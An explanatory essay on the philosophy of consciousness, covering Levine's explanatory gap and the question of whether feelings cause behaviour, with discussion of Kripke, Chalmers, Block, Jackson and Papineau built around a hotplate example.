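# The explanatory gap between brain activity and feeling, and the reverse question of what feelings do

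## Feelings, brain activity and behaviour: the two questions

Feelings, in the broad sense, are any conscious states with a felt quality, such as pain, hunger, thirst, the taste of salt and the look of a red wall. They go together with brain activity, and most people assume they affect behaviour. Philosophers and neuroscientists ask two questions about them. The first is why a given kind of brain activity comes with the feeling it does, or with any feeling at all. The difficulty of answering this question has been called the explanatory gap since the philosopher Joseph Levine wrote about it in 1983. The second is what feelings do, if nerves and muscles already seem enough to produce behaviour. This question dates back to at least the nineteenth century, but the neuroscientist Brian Key and the philosopher Deborah Brown gave it its present name, the reverse question, when they set it against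 Levine's gap in 2024.

### The hotplate

A cook reaches across a stove and puts a hand on a hotplate left on by mistake. Heat excites nerve endings in the skin. Impulses run up the arm to the spinal cord, where other nerve cells pass them on to the muscles, and the arm jerks back. Impulses also go up to the brain, and the hand hurts. The cook swears, holds the hand under the cold tap, avoids using it for a few days, and checks the dial before reaching over that stove again.

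Someone who asks why a cook's hand hurts usually wants to know that the cook touched a hotplate. A doctor could add that the heat damaged the skin and that nerve fibres carried the signal, and a neuroscientist could describe in detail what happens in the brain. The explanatory gap is that none of this explains why this brain activity feels like a burn, rather than like an itch or like nothing.

The reverse question is what the feeling of pain does in the same case. It probably doesn't make the cook pull away, because the hand often comes away from a hot stove before the person feels any pain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epiphenomenalism* (1999) points out. This shows that pain isn't necessary for the withdrawal, but not that pain never causes one. Nor does it show that pain has no effect on what the cook does once the pain has started. Going to the tap, favouring the hand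 and glancing at the dial are more plausible effects of the feeling. But nerve cells drive the muscles in each of these movements, and other nerve cells drive those, so one can ask at every link whether the feeling added anything.

### How a state feels and what it typically causes

The cook's pain can be described in two ways. One description gives its phenomenal character, which is what it is like for someone to be in a conscious state. *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers, 2002) lists seeing a vivid green, feeling a sharp pain and feeling a deep regret as states that each have a phenomenal character. A burn and a stubbed toe both hurt, but they differ in phenomenal character because they hurt in different ways.

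The other description gives the functional role of the pain, meaning what typically causes it and what it typically causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) has a deliberately simple version. Bodily injury tends to cause pain, which tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. A cook who quietly grips the burning handle of a pan to avoid spilling boiling oil on a child is still in pain. This fits the role because a role is a pattern across many occasions.

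Phenomenal character is defined by how a state feels and functional role by its causes and effects, so the definitions alone don't settle whether a state could play pain's role without hurting, or hurt without playing that role. Both possibilities are disputed. Chalmers thinks that someone could explain every function associated with consciousness, such as discriminating stimuli, reporting them and controlling behaviour, and still sensibly ask why experience accompanies those functions. Mathieson, in *Consciousness, Causation, and Confusion*, objects to researchers who define the felt side of the mind as whatever remains after subtracting the functions, because this definition assumes a separation that needs an argument. Farkas (2022), in *Closing (or at least narrowing) the explanatory gap*, sees a natural fit between feeling and function, because pains feel inherently unpleasant and this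 explains why they cause avoidance.

### Correlation, causation and identity

Suppose a laboratory records the cook's brain over many burns and finds one pattern of activity, N, that is present whenever a burn hurts and absent whenever it doesn't. The laboratory has found a correlation, so a scientist could use N to predict whether a burn hurts, and the reverse.

Several different arrangements would produce that record. N might cause the hurting, or the hurting might cause N. Some earlier event might cause both, as a drop in air pressure makes a barometer fall and brings on a storm, though the barometer doesn't affect the weather. Mind and body might run in step without either affecting the other, a view called parallelism. Or N and the hurting might be the same thing.

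In *Sensations and brain processes* (1959), the philosopher J.J.C. Smart proposed that sensations are identical to brain processes, a view known as the identity theory. Identity differs from even a very tight correlation because, as Smart wrote, "You cannot correlate something with itself." In his example, footprints can be correlated with a burglar because the prints and the man are two things, but Bill Sikes can't be correlated with Bill Sikes. Smart compared sensations to lightning, which is an electrical discharge, not a separate flash that reliably accompanies one. People knew lightning by sight long before physicists described it as a discharge, and the two terms don't mean the same thing. Likewise, the identity theory doesn't require the word "pain" to mean the same as any phrase about neurons.

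Both questions change depending on which of these relations holds. If N causes the hurting, there are two things, and we can ask why this cause has that effect and, separately, whether the effect causes anything itself. If N is the hurting, there is only one, and the hurting does whatever N does, including whatever N contributes to getting the hand under the tap. The "why" question also changes, though whether it goes away is disputed. People who say in everyday speech that the brain "generates" or "produces" pain have chosen causation over identity, often without meaning to.

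Smart could not think of any experiment that would decide between the identity theory and the view that sensations are separate effects of brain processes and have no effects themselves. He therefore argued for the identity theory on grounds of simplicity.

### Causal closure and the main positions

The suspicion that feelings may have no effects comes largely from the principle of causal closure, according to which every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. A sufficient cause is enough by itself to bring about its effect. Barbara Montero's *Varieties of Causal Closure* explains the wording. The clause "that has a cause" allows for events such as the big bang, which may have had no cause. The word "sufficient" rules out a reading on which a bodily movement's physical causes are only part of what produced it, with something nonphysical supplying the rest.

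If the principle is true, someone who traces the cook's trip to the tap backwards, from muscles to motor nerves to brain activity to the heat of the plate, will never reach a gap that only something nonphysical could fill. Philosophers state the principle in stronger and weaker forms. The version above allows a physical event to have a nonphysical cause in addition to its sufficient physical one, and some writers reserve the word "closure" for a stronger version that rules this out. Other versions cover only events in the human body, or require only that physical causes fix the probabilities of their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) sets out these variants and treats the principle as a substantive claim about how the world works, not as true by definition.

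Physicalism is the view that everything, feelings included, is physical or fixed by the physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates "fixed by" with an example from the philosopher David Lewis. A picture made of dots may be symmetrical or cluttered, but two pictures can't differ in these ways unless their dots differ. Likewise, on a physicalist view, anyone physically identical to the cook, in a world physically identical to this one, would also be in pain. Many philosophers think that "fixed by" is too weak on its own to define physicalism, since some opponents of physicalism could accept it too. The identity theory is a strong form of physicalism.

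Dualism is the view that feelings are not physical. Some dualists believe that the mind is a nonphysical thing. Others believe that the cook is a wholly physical thing with some nonphysical properties, such as hurting. Dualists also disagree about something that matters more for the reverse question, which is whether feelings affect the brain. Interactionist dualists think they do. The standard example is Descartes, who supposed that nonphysical events could slightly change the shape of the pineal gland.

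Epiphenomenalism is the view that brain events cause feelings and that feelings have no physical effects. T.H. Huxley, who defended it in 1874, thought the mind was like the whistle on a steam engine, which sounds as the engine runs but does nothing to drive it. William James, who rejected it, illustrated it with a traveller's shadow, which has no influence on the traveller's steps. On this view, a brain event in the cook causes both the hurting and the next brain event. The chain of brain events leads the cook to the tap, and the hurting has no effect on what the cook does.

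Psychologists often use "epiphenomenalism" more loosely, for the claim that consciousness has no effects, whatever it is made of. Halligan and Oakley (2021) apply this idea to pain in *Giving Up on Consciousness as the Ghost in the Machine*. In their account, the same brain processes are enough to produce both the felt hurt and the crying, complaining and protecting of the injured part, and the hurt causes none of these behaviours. They add that feeling and behaviour occur so close together that people naturally think the feeling causes the behaviour.

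### Causing, having a function and explaining

"What do feelings do?" runs together at least three questions: what feelings cause, what they are for, and what they explain.

Causing is the plainest of these relations, but it is easy to misjudge. On a common account, a cause makes a difference to its effect: if the cause occurred, the effect would occur, and if the cause did not occur, the effect would not. Mathieson recommends something close to this, with a version in terms of probabilities for cases where "would" is too strong. But something can pass this test without being a cause. If the barometer had not fallen, there would have been no storm, but only because the air pressure would have been different. Likewise, if the cook's hand had not hurt, the cook might not have gone to the tap, but perhaps only because the brain activity would have been different. Isolating the effect of the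 hurting would mean removing it while leaving everything else in the brain as it was. Nobody knows how to do that or, if the identity theory is right, whether it even makes sense.

When a state causes something, some of its features may play no part. A red brick breaks a window through its weight and speed, and its colour contributes nothing. Mathieson makes the parallel point that a conscious state can cause an action even if its being conscious plays no part. So "pain sent the cook to the tap" could mean that a state that happens to hurt sent the cook there, or that it did so because it hurts. Nearly everyone can accept the first, weaker claim, and the reverse question is about the second. Showing that brain activity came before the pain does not settle that question, because the pain could have a cause and still cause the action.

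Something has a function, in the sense used here, if it exists because of some benefit it brings. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive, and the noise is a by-product. Function in this sense differs from functional role. Pain that persists for years after an injury has healed still has causes and effects, so it has a functional role, but it may do its owner no good. Researchers have not settled what benefit, if any, feelings bring. *What is consciousness and what it is for* (2025) describes the biological function of consciousness as still unknown, and notes that many authors assign it none. LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are depends on what one thinks consciousness is*, doubts that consciousness is a single thing and considers the adaptive value of three kinds separately.

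An explanation answers someone's question about why a thing happened. "Because it hurt" explains the cook's behaviour well enough for everyday conversation. Explanations often cite causes, but an explanation is not the same thing as the causes it cites. Most philosophers believe that a state of mind can explain an action only if it helped to cause it, though a minority deny this, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

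The hotplate example shows that what pain causes can differ from what it is for. If the pain makes the cook yell and the yell wakes a baby next door, the pain caused the waking, but nobody would think that pain exists to wake babies. Now suppose people feel pain because it taught their ancestors to keep away from hot things. Then pain has a function, which is to change what the cook does at the next stove, even if the hand left this one before anything hurt. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that pain is useless because it came too late for the withdrawal, or that it must have moved the hand because it is useful.

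People's explanations of behaviour do not always match its causes. Suppose a cook touches a hot plate and feels pain only after jerking away. "I pulled away because it hurt" is then false as a causal account, but a bystander can still infer from it that the plate was hot, that the cook was not fooling about and that it would be wise not to touch it, because the heat caused both the jerk and the pain. Key and Brown base their answer to the reverse question on this kind of possibility, proposing that a feeling explains behaviour to the one who has it but does not cause the behaviour. A feeling can also affect behaviour without appearing in the explanation. A burn that keeps throbbing may leave the cook short-tempered all evening, and the cook may sincerely blame the traffic.

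## Levine's argument for an explanatory gap

Levine (1983) argued that even if the laboratory in the hotplate example established that its pattern of brain activity, N, is the cook's pain, and nobody doubted the result, people would still not understand why N hurts. He reached this claim in *Materialism and Qualia* by reworking an argument against physicalism by the philosopher Saul Kripke. "Materialism" is another word for physicalism, and "qualia" are the felt qualities of conscious states.

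### Kripke on heat and pain

Kripke (1980), in *Naming and Necessity*, focused on a version of the identity theory that says pain is the stimulation of C-fibres. C-fibres are thin nerve fibres that carry pain signals, and philosophers use them as a stand-in for whatever physical process turns out to accompany pain. Kripke admitted that he knew virtually nothing about them and thought his argument would work as well with another process.

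The argument starts from Kripke's idea of a rigid designator, an expression that picks out the same thing in every possible situation in which that thing exists. "Benjamin Franklin" is a rigid designator, but "the inventor of bifocals" is not, because someone else could have invented bifocals. A true identity statement with a rigid designator on each side could not have been false. For example, Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, so there is no possible situation in which they were two men. Kripke held that "heat", "molecular motion", "pain" and "C-fibre stimulation" are all rigid, so if pain is C-fibre stimulation, neither could exist without the other.

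But a person's C-fibres could apparently fire without the person feeling anything, and a creature without C-fibres could apparently be in pain. The claim that pain is C-fibre firing therefore seems contingent, meaning that it seems it might have been false. An identity theorist has to show that this appearance is an illusion.

The identity of heat with molecular motion also seems contingent, and here Kripke thought he could explain the illusion. People pick out heat by the sensation it gives them. Someone who tries to imagine heat without molecular motion really imagines something else that produces that sensation. Someone who tries to imagine molecular motion without heat really imagines creatures who don't feel the motion as heat. Both situations are possible, but neither contains heat without molecular motion or molecular motion without heat.

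The same explanation fails for pain. It would require that someone who seems to imagine pain without C-fibres is only imagining something that feels like pain, but whatever feels like pain is pain. A fire can be hot when nobody feels it, and a person can have the sensation of heat when nothing hot is near, but pain and the feeling of pain cannot occur without each other.

Kripke also illustrated the point by imagining God creating the world. To create heat, God need only set molecules moving, and a fire would then heat even an uninhabited planet. Making the motion feel hot is a further task, because it requires creatures with sensations. After creating C-fibres and their stimulation, God still seems to have to make the stimulation feel like pain instead of a tickle, warmth, or nothing. If the stimulation were the pain, God would have nothing more to do.

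Kripke allowed that an identity theorist might find some other way to explain the appearance of contingency. He concluded only that his considerations "tell heavily against the usual forms of materialism".

### From what exists to what is explained

Levine shared Kripke's intuition about pain but thought it supported a different conclusion. The intuition shows only that people can imagine pain without C-fibre firing, and Kripke himself had shown that what seems possible may not be. Kripke trusted the intuition in this case because, he argued, pain cannot differ from how it seems. Levine restated his own argument in *On Leaving Out What It's Like* (1993), where he replied that Kripke's reason isn't enough. Even if every state that seems painful is a pain, someone still has to show that a person could be in such a state without C-fibres firing, and the fact that this seems possible doesn't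 show it.

Levine thought it would be a mistake for a physicalist to stop there and ignore the intuition, because that wouldn't explain why the intuition survives reflection for pain but not for heat. He answered that the heat identity explains everything about heat that needs explaining, but the pain identity leaves something about pain unexplained.

Before anyone knew what heat was, people knew that it caused sensations of warmth, made mercury rise in thermometers and made some gases rise. Chemistry and physics explain how moving molecules could have these effects. Levine argued that someone who understands this has nothing further to ask about heat, because before we discovered what heat was, our notion of it was just the notion of something that had these effects.

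On a physical account of pain, a sharp piece of metal pierces the skin and excites nerve endings, which excite C-fibres, which set off various kinds of avoidance. Levine agreed that this explains how pain warns people of damage and keeps them away from it, which is part of what we mean by "pain". But how pain feels is also part of what we mean, and nothing about C-fibre firing seems to suit it to that feeling more than to any other. The physical account leaves the way pain feels as a brute fact, one with no further explanation.

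Levine thought the point was easier to see with colour. Let R be the complete physical story of what happens when someone sees red, from the wavelengths that reach the retina to the processing that follows, and let G be the same for green. R accounts for the person's ability to tell ripe McIntosh apples from cucumbers. It doesn't account for why apples look the way they do to the person, because we can just as easily imagine G going with that look and R with the look of cucumbers.

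Levine accepted that identifying heat with molecular motion also leaves something out, because it doesn't explain why warmth feels as it does. But the feeling of warmth is a state of the person, so asking why it feels that way raises the same problem about experience again. The heat identity is complete only if we count the feeling as an effect of heat on people and not as part of heat.

He then used the gap to explain Kripke's intuition. If nothing about C-fibre firing explains the feeling of pain, we can easily imagine either without the other. Levine credited this thought to John Locke, who believed that God attached our sensations to the motions of tiny particles and could have attached them differently. As long as two things seem stuck together arbitrarily, Levine wrote, "imagination will pry them apart". This explains why pain and C-fibre firing seem separable, whether or not they are.

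### The boiling-point test

In a 1993 paper, Levine distinguished two meanings of the complaint that physicalism "leaves out" feelings. It may mean that no physical description refers to feelings, as a dualist believes, or that a physical description could refer to a feeling without explaining it. Levine argued that thought experiments like Kripke's support only the complaint about explanation.

He also gave a clearer test of when an explanation is complete. Someone who understands it should be unable to conceive of the facts it cites without the thing it explains. His example was the boiling of water. H2O molecules attract one another and move at various speeds, and some near the surface move fast enough to escape. As the water heats up, more of them move fast enough to escape, and the pressure they exert rises. When it equals the pressure of the atmosphere, large bubbles form and the water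 boils. Levine claimed that anyone who knows enough of this story, and holds the rest of chemistry constant, cannot conceive of H2O failing to boil at 212°F at sea level. But however much someone learns about the nerves and brain, it still seems coherent that all the same activity could occur in a person who feels nothing.

Levine also used the test to describe the difference between water and pain without relying on Kripke's explanation of illusions. One can conceive of a liquid other than H2O that looks and behaves like water, but not of H2O that fails to behave like water. With pain, one can conceive of the feeling without C-fibre firing and also of C-fibre firing without the feeling, and the conceivability of the second case reveals the gap.

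Levine had said in 1983 that the gap makes the separation easy to imagine, and here he uses that ease as evidence of the gap. This need not be circular, since a doctor can infer an infection from a fever even though infections cause fevers. But the inference is only as good as the case against other causes, and many physicalists think the intuition has another cause, such as the special way people think about their own experiences.

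Levine traced the difference between water and pain to our concepts. Chemists identified water with H2O in two steps. They started with an idea of what water does, such as stay liquid at room temperature and freeze and boil at certain temperatures, and then discovered that H2O does these things. It is hard to see what else being water could require. We can't take the first step with the look of red, because we pick it out by how it looks and not by what it does.

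Levine admitted that he lacked the theory of concepts that this account needs. If our concept of water consists of all our beliefs about how water behaves, then every discovery about water changes the concept, and it is hard to explain how chemists learned something about the same stuff that people had been drinking. If the concept consists of only some of those beliefs, someone has to say which, and Levine thought that for any belief one chose, we could imagine a person who lacked it and still had the concept.

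### Functionalism and the nation of China

In 1983 many physicalists were functionalists and would have denied that pain is C-fibre firing. Functionalists hold that to have a feeling is to be in a state with a certain functional role, whatever physical thing fills that role. They often compare the mind to software that can run on different hardware. On this view, a creature without C-fibres could feel pain, because something else in it could fill the same role.

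Levine replied that Kripke's argument also applies to functionalism. Let F be a complete functional description of pain. Functionalists are committed to the claim that being in pain is being in state F. If that claim is true, it is necessarily true. But it seems that something could be in state F and feel nothing. Levine took an example of this from the philosopher Ned Block.

Block (1978), in *The China Brain*, asks the reader to imagine a body that looks human but has little men in its head instead of a brain. Each man has one simple job, such as pressing a certain button when a certain light comes on, and together they produce the same responses your brain would. Block then replaces the little men with the billion people of China, who run an artificial body for one hour using two-way radios and letters displayed on satellites that everyone can see. The system has your functional organisation,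 so functionalists have to say that it has your feelings, but Block thought there was reason to doubt that it had any.

Block admitted that a lump of grey tissue doesn't look like something that could feel either. But people know that they have both brains and feelings, so they know that the two can go together, and they know nothing comparable about a billion people with radios. Besides, someone designed the system to mimic a person, and the design explains its screams and winces without assuming any pain. This puts the burden of proof on the functionalist, though Block conceded that someone might still explain away the apparent absurdity. Levine needed less from the example than Block did, only that the nation could conceivably be in state F without being in pain, because then F doesn't explain the pain.

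Functionalists also face the problem of swapped colours. Two people might sort, name and prefer coloured things in the same way, although apples look to one of them the way cucumbers look to the other. Some functionalists responded that the right functional organisation is enough for being conscious, but that the physical state filling a given role determines how it feels. Levine pointed out that this again identifies a feeling directly with a physical state, so Kripke's original argument applies. If functionalists reject this view of physical states, one can still ask why the state that plays the functional role of pain should feel the way pain does.

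The swap is more convincing for some feelings than for others. Farkas thinks that red and green are a very special case. She doubts that pleasure or the smell of petrol could take over the role of pain, partly because a pain has a felt location that leads people to the injury and a smell doesn't. She also cites the philosopher C.L. Hardin, who argued that even red and green could not change places unnoticed, because of the way colours resemble and differ from one another. These doubts weaken Levine's colour example, but they don't affect Block's case, in which the feeling is missing altogether.

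### C-fibres or D-valves

Levine argued that even if pain is identical to some physical state, the gap prevents people from finding out exactly which one.

Suppose researchers find that pain and C-fibre firing always occur together in humans, and then meet aliens who wince, complain and nurse their injuries as humans do. The aliens have hydraulic nervous systems without C-fibres, an idea Levine borrowed from the philosopher David Lewis, and their D-valves open when they are hurt. The aliens do not feel pain as humans do if pain is C-fibre firing, but they do if pain is the broader state of having either C-fibres firing or D-valves opening. Researchers can't tell which hypothesis is true by observing humans, because humans have no D-valves and both hypotheses fit them equally well. Observing the aliens doesn't help either, since an injured alien would behave the same way under both.

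The difficulty is general, though an either-or state may look contrived. Someone who believes that pain is a kind of physical state still has to say how different a creature's nerves can be from ours before its pain stops feeling like ours. Functionalists have to say how different its functional organisation can be. An explanation of why C-fibre firing hurts would settle this, because researchers could check whether the opening of D-valves has the properties that make C-fibre firing hurt.

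The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had argued that the either-or state can be ruled out because, in human beings, C-fibre firing alone produces the effects of pain. Levine objected that this assumes that whatever explains the effects of pain also explains how it feels, which is the point in dispute.

Ten years later he wrote that we would identify a feeling with a physical property precisely because the property explained what the feeling does. He seems to concede here that evidence can support such an identity after all. Polcyn (2005) builds on this remark in *Phenomenal Consciousness and the Explanatory Gap*, arguing that people could have all the evidence they need to believe that pain is C-fibre firing and still not understand how it could be. The remark and the corollary are compatible if the evidence justifies identifying the cook's pain with something in the cook's brain but doesn't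 show how much else belongs to the same kind. We could then know roughly what human pain is without knowing whether the aliens feel pain.

### The gravitational constant

Levine raised a worry about his own argument. The laws of gravity explain why things fall, but they include the gravitational constant, which sets how strongly masses attract one another. As Levine understood it, this number doesn't follow from any more basic law. People accept it as a brute fact and still don't find falling apples mysterious. So it is unclear why anyone should demand an explanation of the link between C-fibre firing and pain.

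Levine said that he could not answer fully without a theory of what makes something intelligible and of when it is reasonable to stop asking. The philosopher Carl Hempel's well-known account, in which explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and a description of the situation, was not enough. We can deduce that the cook is in pain from "pain is C-fibre firing" and the fact that the cook's C-fibres are firing, but this does not help us understand why it hurts.

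Even so, Levine gave two reasons for expecting an explanation. First, the gravitational constant belongs to basic physics, whereas consciousness appears only in large and highly organised systems, where a brute fact would be odd. He took physicalism to imply that everything above the level of basic physics is made intelligible by some mechanism at the level of basic physics. Second, the gap explains why the pain identity still seems contingent when the heat identity no longer does. Anyone who says that nothing is missing in the case of pain has to explain this difference in another way.

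The argument about levels should persuade only people who accept that kind of physicalism. A dualist can reply that the link between brain states and feelings is as basic as gravity.

### The hard problem, zombies and Mary

In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), Chalmers divided the study of consciousness into "easy" problems and a hard one. The easy problems concern functions, such as bringing information together and switching between sleep and waking. They may take a century or two to solve, but researchers know that a solution would specify a mechanism that performs the function. The hard problem is why experience accompanies the performance of these functions. Chalmers used Levine's term "explanatory gap" for the gap between the functions and the experience.

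Chalmers's comparison with genes is close to Levine's with heat. Someone who accepts that DNA stores and passes on hereditary information, but complains that nobody has explained how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word "gene", whereas someone can ask why the brain's processing of information comes with experience without misunderstanding anything. Chalmers applied this to a theory by Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who had suggested that rhythms of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex are the basis of consciousness. He wrote that the rhythms might explain how the brain combines the colour and shape of an object, but that the theory doesn't explain why they should give rise to experience.

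The hard problem and the explanatory gap are nearly the same problem, with a difference of emphasis. Farkas reads Levine's 1983 paper as asking why a brain process goes with this feeling instead of another, which is a narrower question than why it goes with any feeling at all. By 1993 Levine was asking both. Levine and Chalmers differ more in their conclusions. Chalmers proposed that experience is a fundamental feature of the world, like mass and electric charge, and that basic psychophysical laws link physical processes to experiences. These laws would add to the laws of physics without interfering with them. He called this position naturalistic dualism. In a note, he rejected the view, which he attributed to Levine among others, that experience could be physical despite the gap.

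The zombie argument is meant to show that this view is wrong. In philosophy, a zombie is a being physically identical to a conscious person but without any experience. Few people think that zombies exist. Chalmers argues that they are conceivable, because their description contains no contradiction, and that if they are conceivable, they are possible, in the sense that God could have made a world of them. If they are possible, he argues, the physical facts don't guarantee consciousness, so consciousness is something more than the physical.

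Levine agreed that beings like this are conceivable, and his boiling-point test relies on that. But he denied that this makes them possible. He thought even our clearest ideas might not match what is possible, so feelings may be physical even though we can coherently describe a world with the same physical events and no feelings. Chalmers objects that in other cases, such as water and genes, a person who knew all the physical facts could work out the identity. He thinks an identity that nobody could work out looks more like a basic law connecting two different things. Other physicalists reply that no identity needs explaining.

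Levine also considered a subtler objection. People once thought the Morning Star and the Evening Star were two things, although both are Venus. They could do so because Venus has two properties, appearing in one place in the morning and in another in the evening. So if someone can think of one state both as a feeling and as a brain state, perhaps that state also has two properties, a felt one and a physical one. Levine accepted that there must be two properties but denied that one must be felt and the other physical. One could be the property of being what I am now consciously experiencing, and the other the property of being the state that normally causes certain behaviour. A physicalist can accept that these differ and still hold that the felt quality is physical.

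The knowledge argument of Jackson (1982), in *The Qualia Problem*, concerns what a person can learn. Jackson describes Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into the same two groups every time because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one red. Jackson says scientists could find out everything about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what his extra colour is like. His more famous example is Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, learning about the world from a black-and-white screen. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, her lessons cover "everything in completed physics, chemistry, and neurophysiology", including the functional roles of mental states. When she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time, she learns something. Jackson concludes that she had all the physical information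 before but did not know everything, and that physicalism is therefore false.

Levine accepted that Mary learns something, but replied with an argument from the philosopher Terence Horgan that "physical information" can mean two things. It can mean information in the vocabulary of the physical sciences, and Mary does gain information that is not of this kind. It can also mean information about physical events, in any vocabulary. In that sense her new knowledge may be physical, because she may have found a new way of knowing about an event she had already studied. Levine added that it is no surprise if a person has to be in a state to know what being in it is like. Jackson later changed his mind. The Montreal Review's *Brian McLaughlin On the Problem of Consciousness* describes him as a former champion of qualia who now thinks that experience simply represents the world.

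### Why Levine remained a physicalist

These replies show only that physicalism could be true, as Levine acknowledged. He believed it was true because feelings affect behaviour. If feelings are not physical, he wrote in 1993, it becomes very difficult to understand how they could help to produce behaviour or perceptual beliefs. He noted that Jackson had recognised this difficulty and accepted epiphenomenalism. Levine thought that anyone unwilling to accept that conclusion had to either show how nonphysical feelings could affect the body or become a physicalist. His case therefore assumes an answer to the reverse question, namely that feelings affect behaviour. Someone who gives up that assumption loses Levine's main reason for thinking that the gap is only in explanation.

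Levine's confidence in physicalism later weakened. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Quality and Content*, a review of his 2018 collection of essays, quotes him as having "come closer to Chalmers". He had begun to treat the gap as evidence, though not proof, that consciousness is not physical. According to Closer To Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, he has since leaned towards the view that feelings arise from brain states under basic psychophysical laws, which would make a world of zombies possible after all.

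## Physicalist replies: does an identity need explaining?

Some physicalists, known as illusionists, deny that feelings have the felt qualities that Levine wanted explained. Many others agree that burns hurt, and that it seems mysterious why a brain process should hurt, but still think that the cook's pain is a brain process. They have to explain why this seems mysterious if physicalism is true.

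### Nobody asks why water is H2O

The philosopher David Papineau, in *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap?*, traces the mystery to disbelief. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An identity could not have been otherwise, so there is nothing about it to explain.
2. If pain is C-fibre firing, someone who fully believes this has no reason to ask why C-fibre firing comes with pain.
3. People who say they believe it go on asking.
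4. So they don't fully believe it.

It makes sense to ask why Samuel Clemens had two names, but not why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens. Likewise, people who learn that water is H2O don't ask why there is water wherever there is H2O. If pain were something extra that C-fibres produced, it would be reasonable to ask why they produce pain and not an itch. Papineau thinks people, including physicalists, keep asking because they still picture pain this way.

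He offers two signs of this. Physicalists often say that the brain "gives rise to" feelings, but nobody says that H2O gives rise to water. They also find zombies imaginable, at least at first. Someone who knows that Cicero and Tully were the same man cannot make sense of Cicero existing without Tully, and a physicalist who really believed that pain was C-fibre firing should find the firing without the pain just as absurd.

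Papineau also uses this idea to answer Kripke, who challenged physicalists to explain why the identity of pain with C-fibre firing seems contingent. Papineau replies that the identity seems false rather than contingently true, as "Cicero is Tully" seems false to someone who takes them for two men. If so, physicalists only have to explain why people make this mistake.

Papineau's own explanation is that people conclude that talk of C-fibres leaves the pain out because thinking about pain often involves having or imagining one, whereas thinking about C-fibres doesn't feel like anything in particular. But a thought can be about measles without giving anyone measles. The philosopher Pär Sundström objected that people should then also resist the claim that the experience of seeing red is John's most salient current experience, and they don't seem to. Papineau took the objection seriously. He suggested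 that people may quietly imagine red when they think of John's experience, and he wanted experiments to test this.

He denies that the intuition supports dualism. If causal closure holds, nonphysical feelings can't cause anyone's beliefs, so people would be just as likely to believe dualism if it were false. This argument doesn't work against interactionist dualists, who reject closure.

Levine doesn't need to claim that identities in general call for explanation. *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy* (Balog 2012) describes the argument of his 2001 book *Purple Haze* in terms of what someone who knows the science can make sense of. Someone who knows enough chemistry can't make sense of the suggestion that water is something other than H2O that merely accompanies it, but someone who knows all the neuroscience can still make sense of the same suggestion about pain and C-fibre firing.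 So the question of why C-fibre firing hurts is still intelligible when all the facts are known, while the matching question about water is not.

Papineau and Levine therefore agree about how people react but disagree about why. Papineau thinks the question stays open because people don't believe the identity, whereas Levine thinks people find the identity hard to believe because it doesn't settle the question. It would help to know whether someone who fully believed the identity would still ask. The philosopher Richard Rorty thought that people who grew up in a physicalist community would find nothing puzzling here. But Papineau suspects that the resistance comes from the way human minds are built and would outlast any change of culture, so on his view there may never be anyone who fully believes the identity.

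Papineau has a stronger argument when he challenges his opponents to name a fact that physicalists can't explain. If pain is C-fibre firing, physicalists can explain why pain makes people avoid things, because C-fibre firing does. They can also support the identity with ordinary evidence, such as findings that pain and C-fibre firing occur together and have the same causes and effects.

This evidence helps less with Levine's aliens, whose D-valves open when they are hurt. Papineau allows that pain may be a more general state, which C-fibre firing realises in humans and something else realises in other creatures. He thinks researchers could identify this state from pain's causes and effects. Levine had already objected to this step in his reply to Shoemaker. Even if identities need no explaining, someone still has to establish which identity is true.

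### Two ways of thinking about one thing

Many physicalists accept that the gap is real but attribute it to our concepts. A phenomenal concept is a way of thinking about a feeling that a person normally acquires by having it. The cook uses one when thinking of the burn as "that feeling". A neuroscientist who thinks of the same event as brain activity N uses a physical concept.

Philosophers call this reply the phenomenal concept strategy, and it has three premises. The first is that people have phenomenal concepts, which work differently from their other concepts. The second is that anyone with such concepts would find an explanatory gap, even if feelings were brain states. The third is that physical science can, at least in principle, explain how people come to have these concepts. If all three are true, physicalists should expect people to find a gap, and finding one is no evidence against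 physicalism.

Supporters disagree about what makes these concepts special. Brian Loar compared them with the ability to recognise a kind of cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. Others compare them with "now", since someone could know the time of every event in history and still not know what time it is now. On Balog's favoured account, a phenomenal concept contains the feeling it is about. When the cook thinks "this pain", the pain is part of the thought, which is why the thought is about pain. A thought about water can involve any neurons, as long as it is connected with water in the right way. Papineau has a similar view and compares using a phenomenal concept with putting a word in quotation marks to talk about the word.

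On Balog's account, the cook picks out the pain directly, not by a description of what it does. So no amount of information about neurons will contradict the thought that the neurons might fire without the pain. This would explain why zombies are conceivable even if feelings are nothing more than brain states.

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argued that no version of the phenomenal concept strategy can succeed. He asked whether we can conceive of a zombie that lacks whatever the strategy's supporters say is special about our concepts.

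If we can conceive of the physical facts without C, those facts don't explain C, for the same reason that they don't explain pain. The physicalist has then replaced a gap between the brain and feelings with a gap between the brain and concepts of feelings. If we can't, zombies have C too. But zombies don't have our knowledge of feelings, so C can't explain that knowledge.

The argument depends heavily on the claim that zombies lack some knowledge that we have. Chalmers defends this claim with a zombie version of Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room. When Zombie Mary first sees a red tomato, she becomes able to sort red things together, and she may learn something she could express as "I am in this state now". But she doesn't learn what it is like to see red, because seeing red isn't like anything for her. Murillo-Lara objects that zombies lack a whole kind of mental state that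 people have. If having our knowledge requires all our mental states, zombies would lack that knowledge whatever concepts they had, so their lack of it can't show that the concepts explain nothing.

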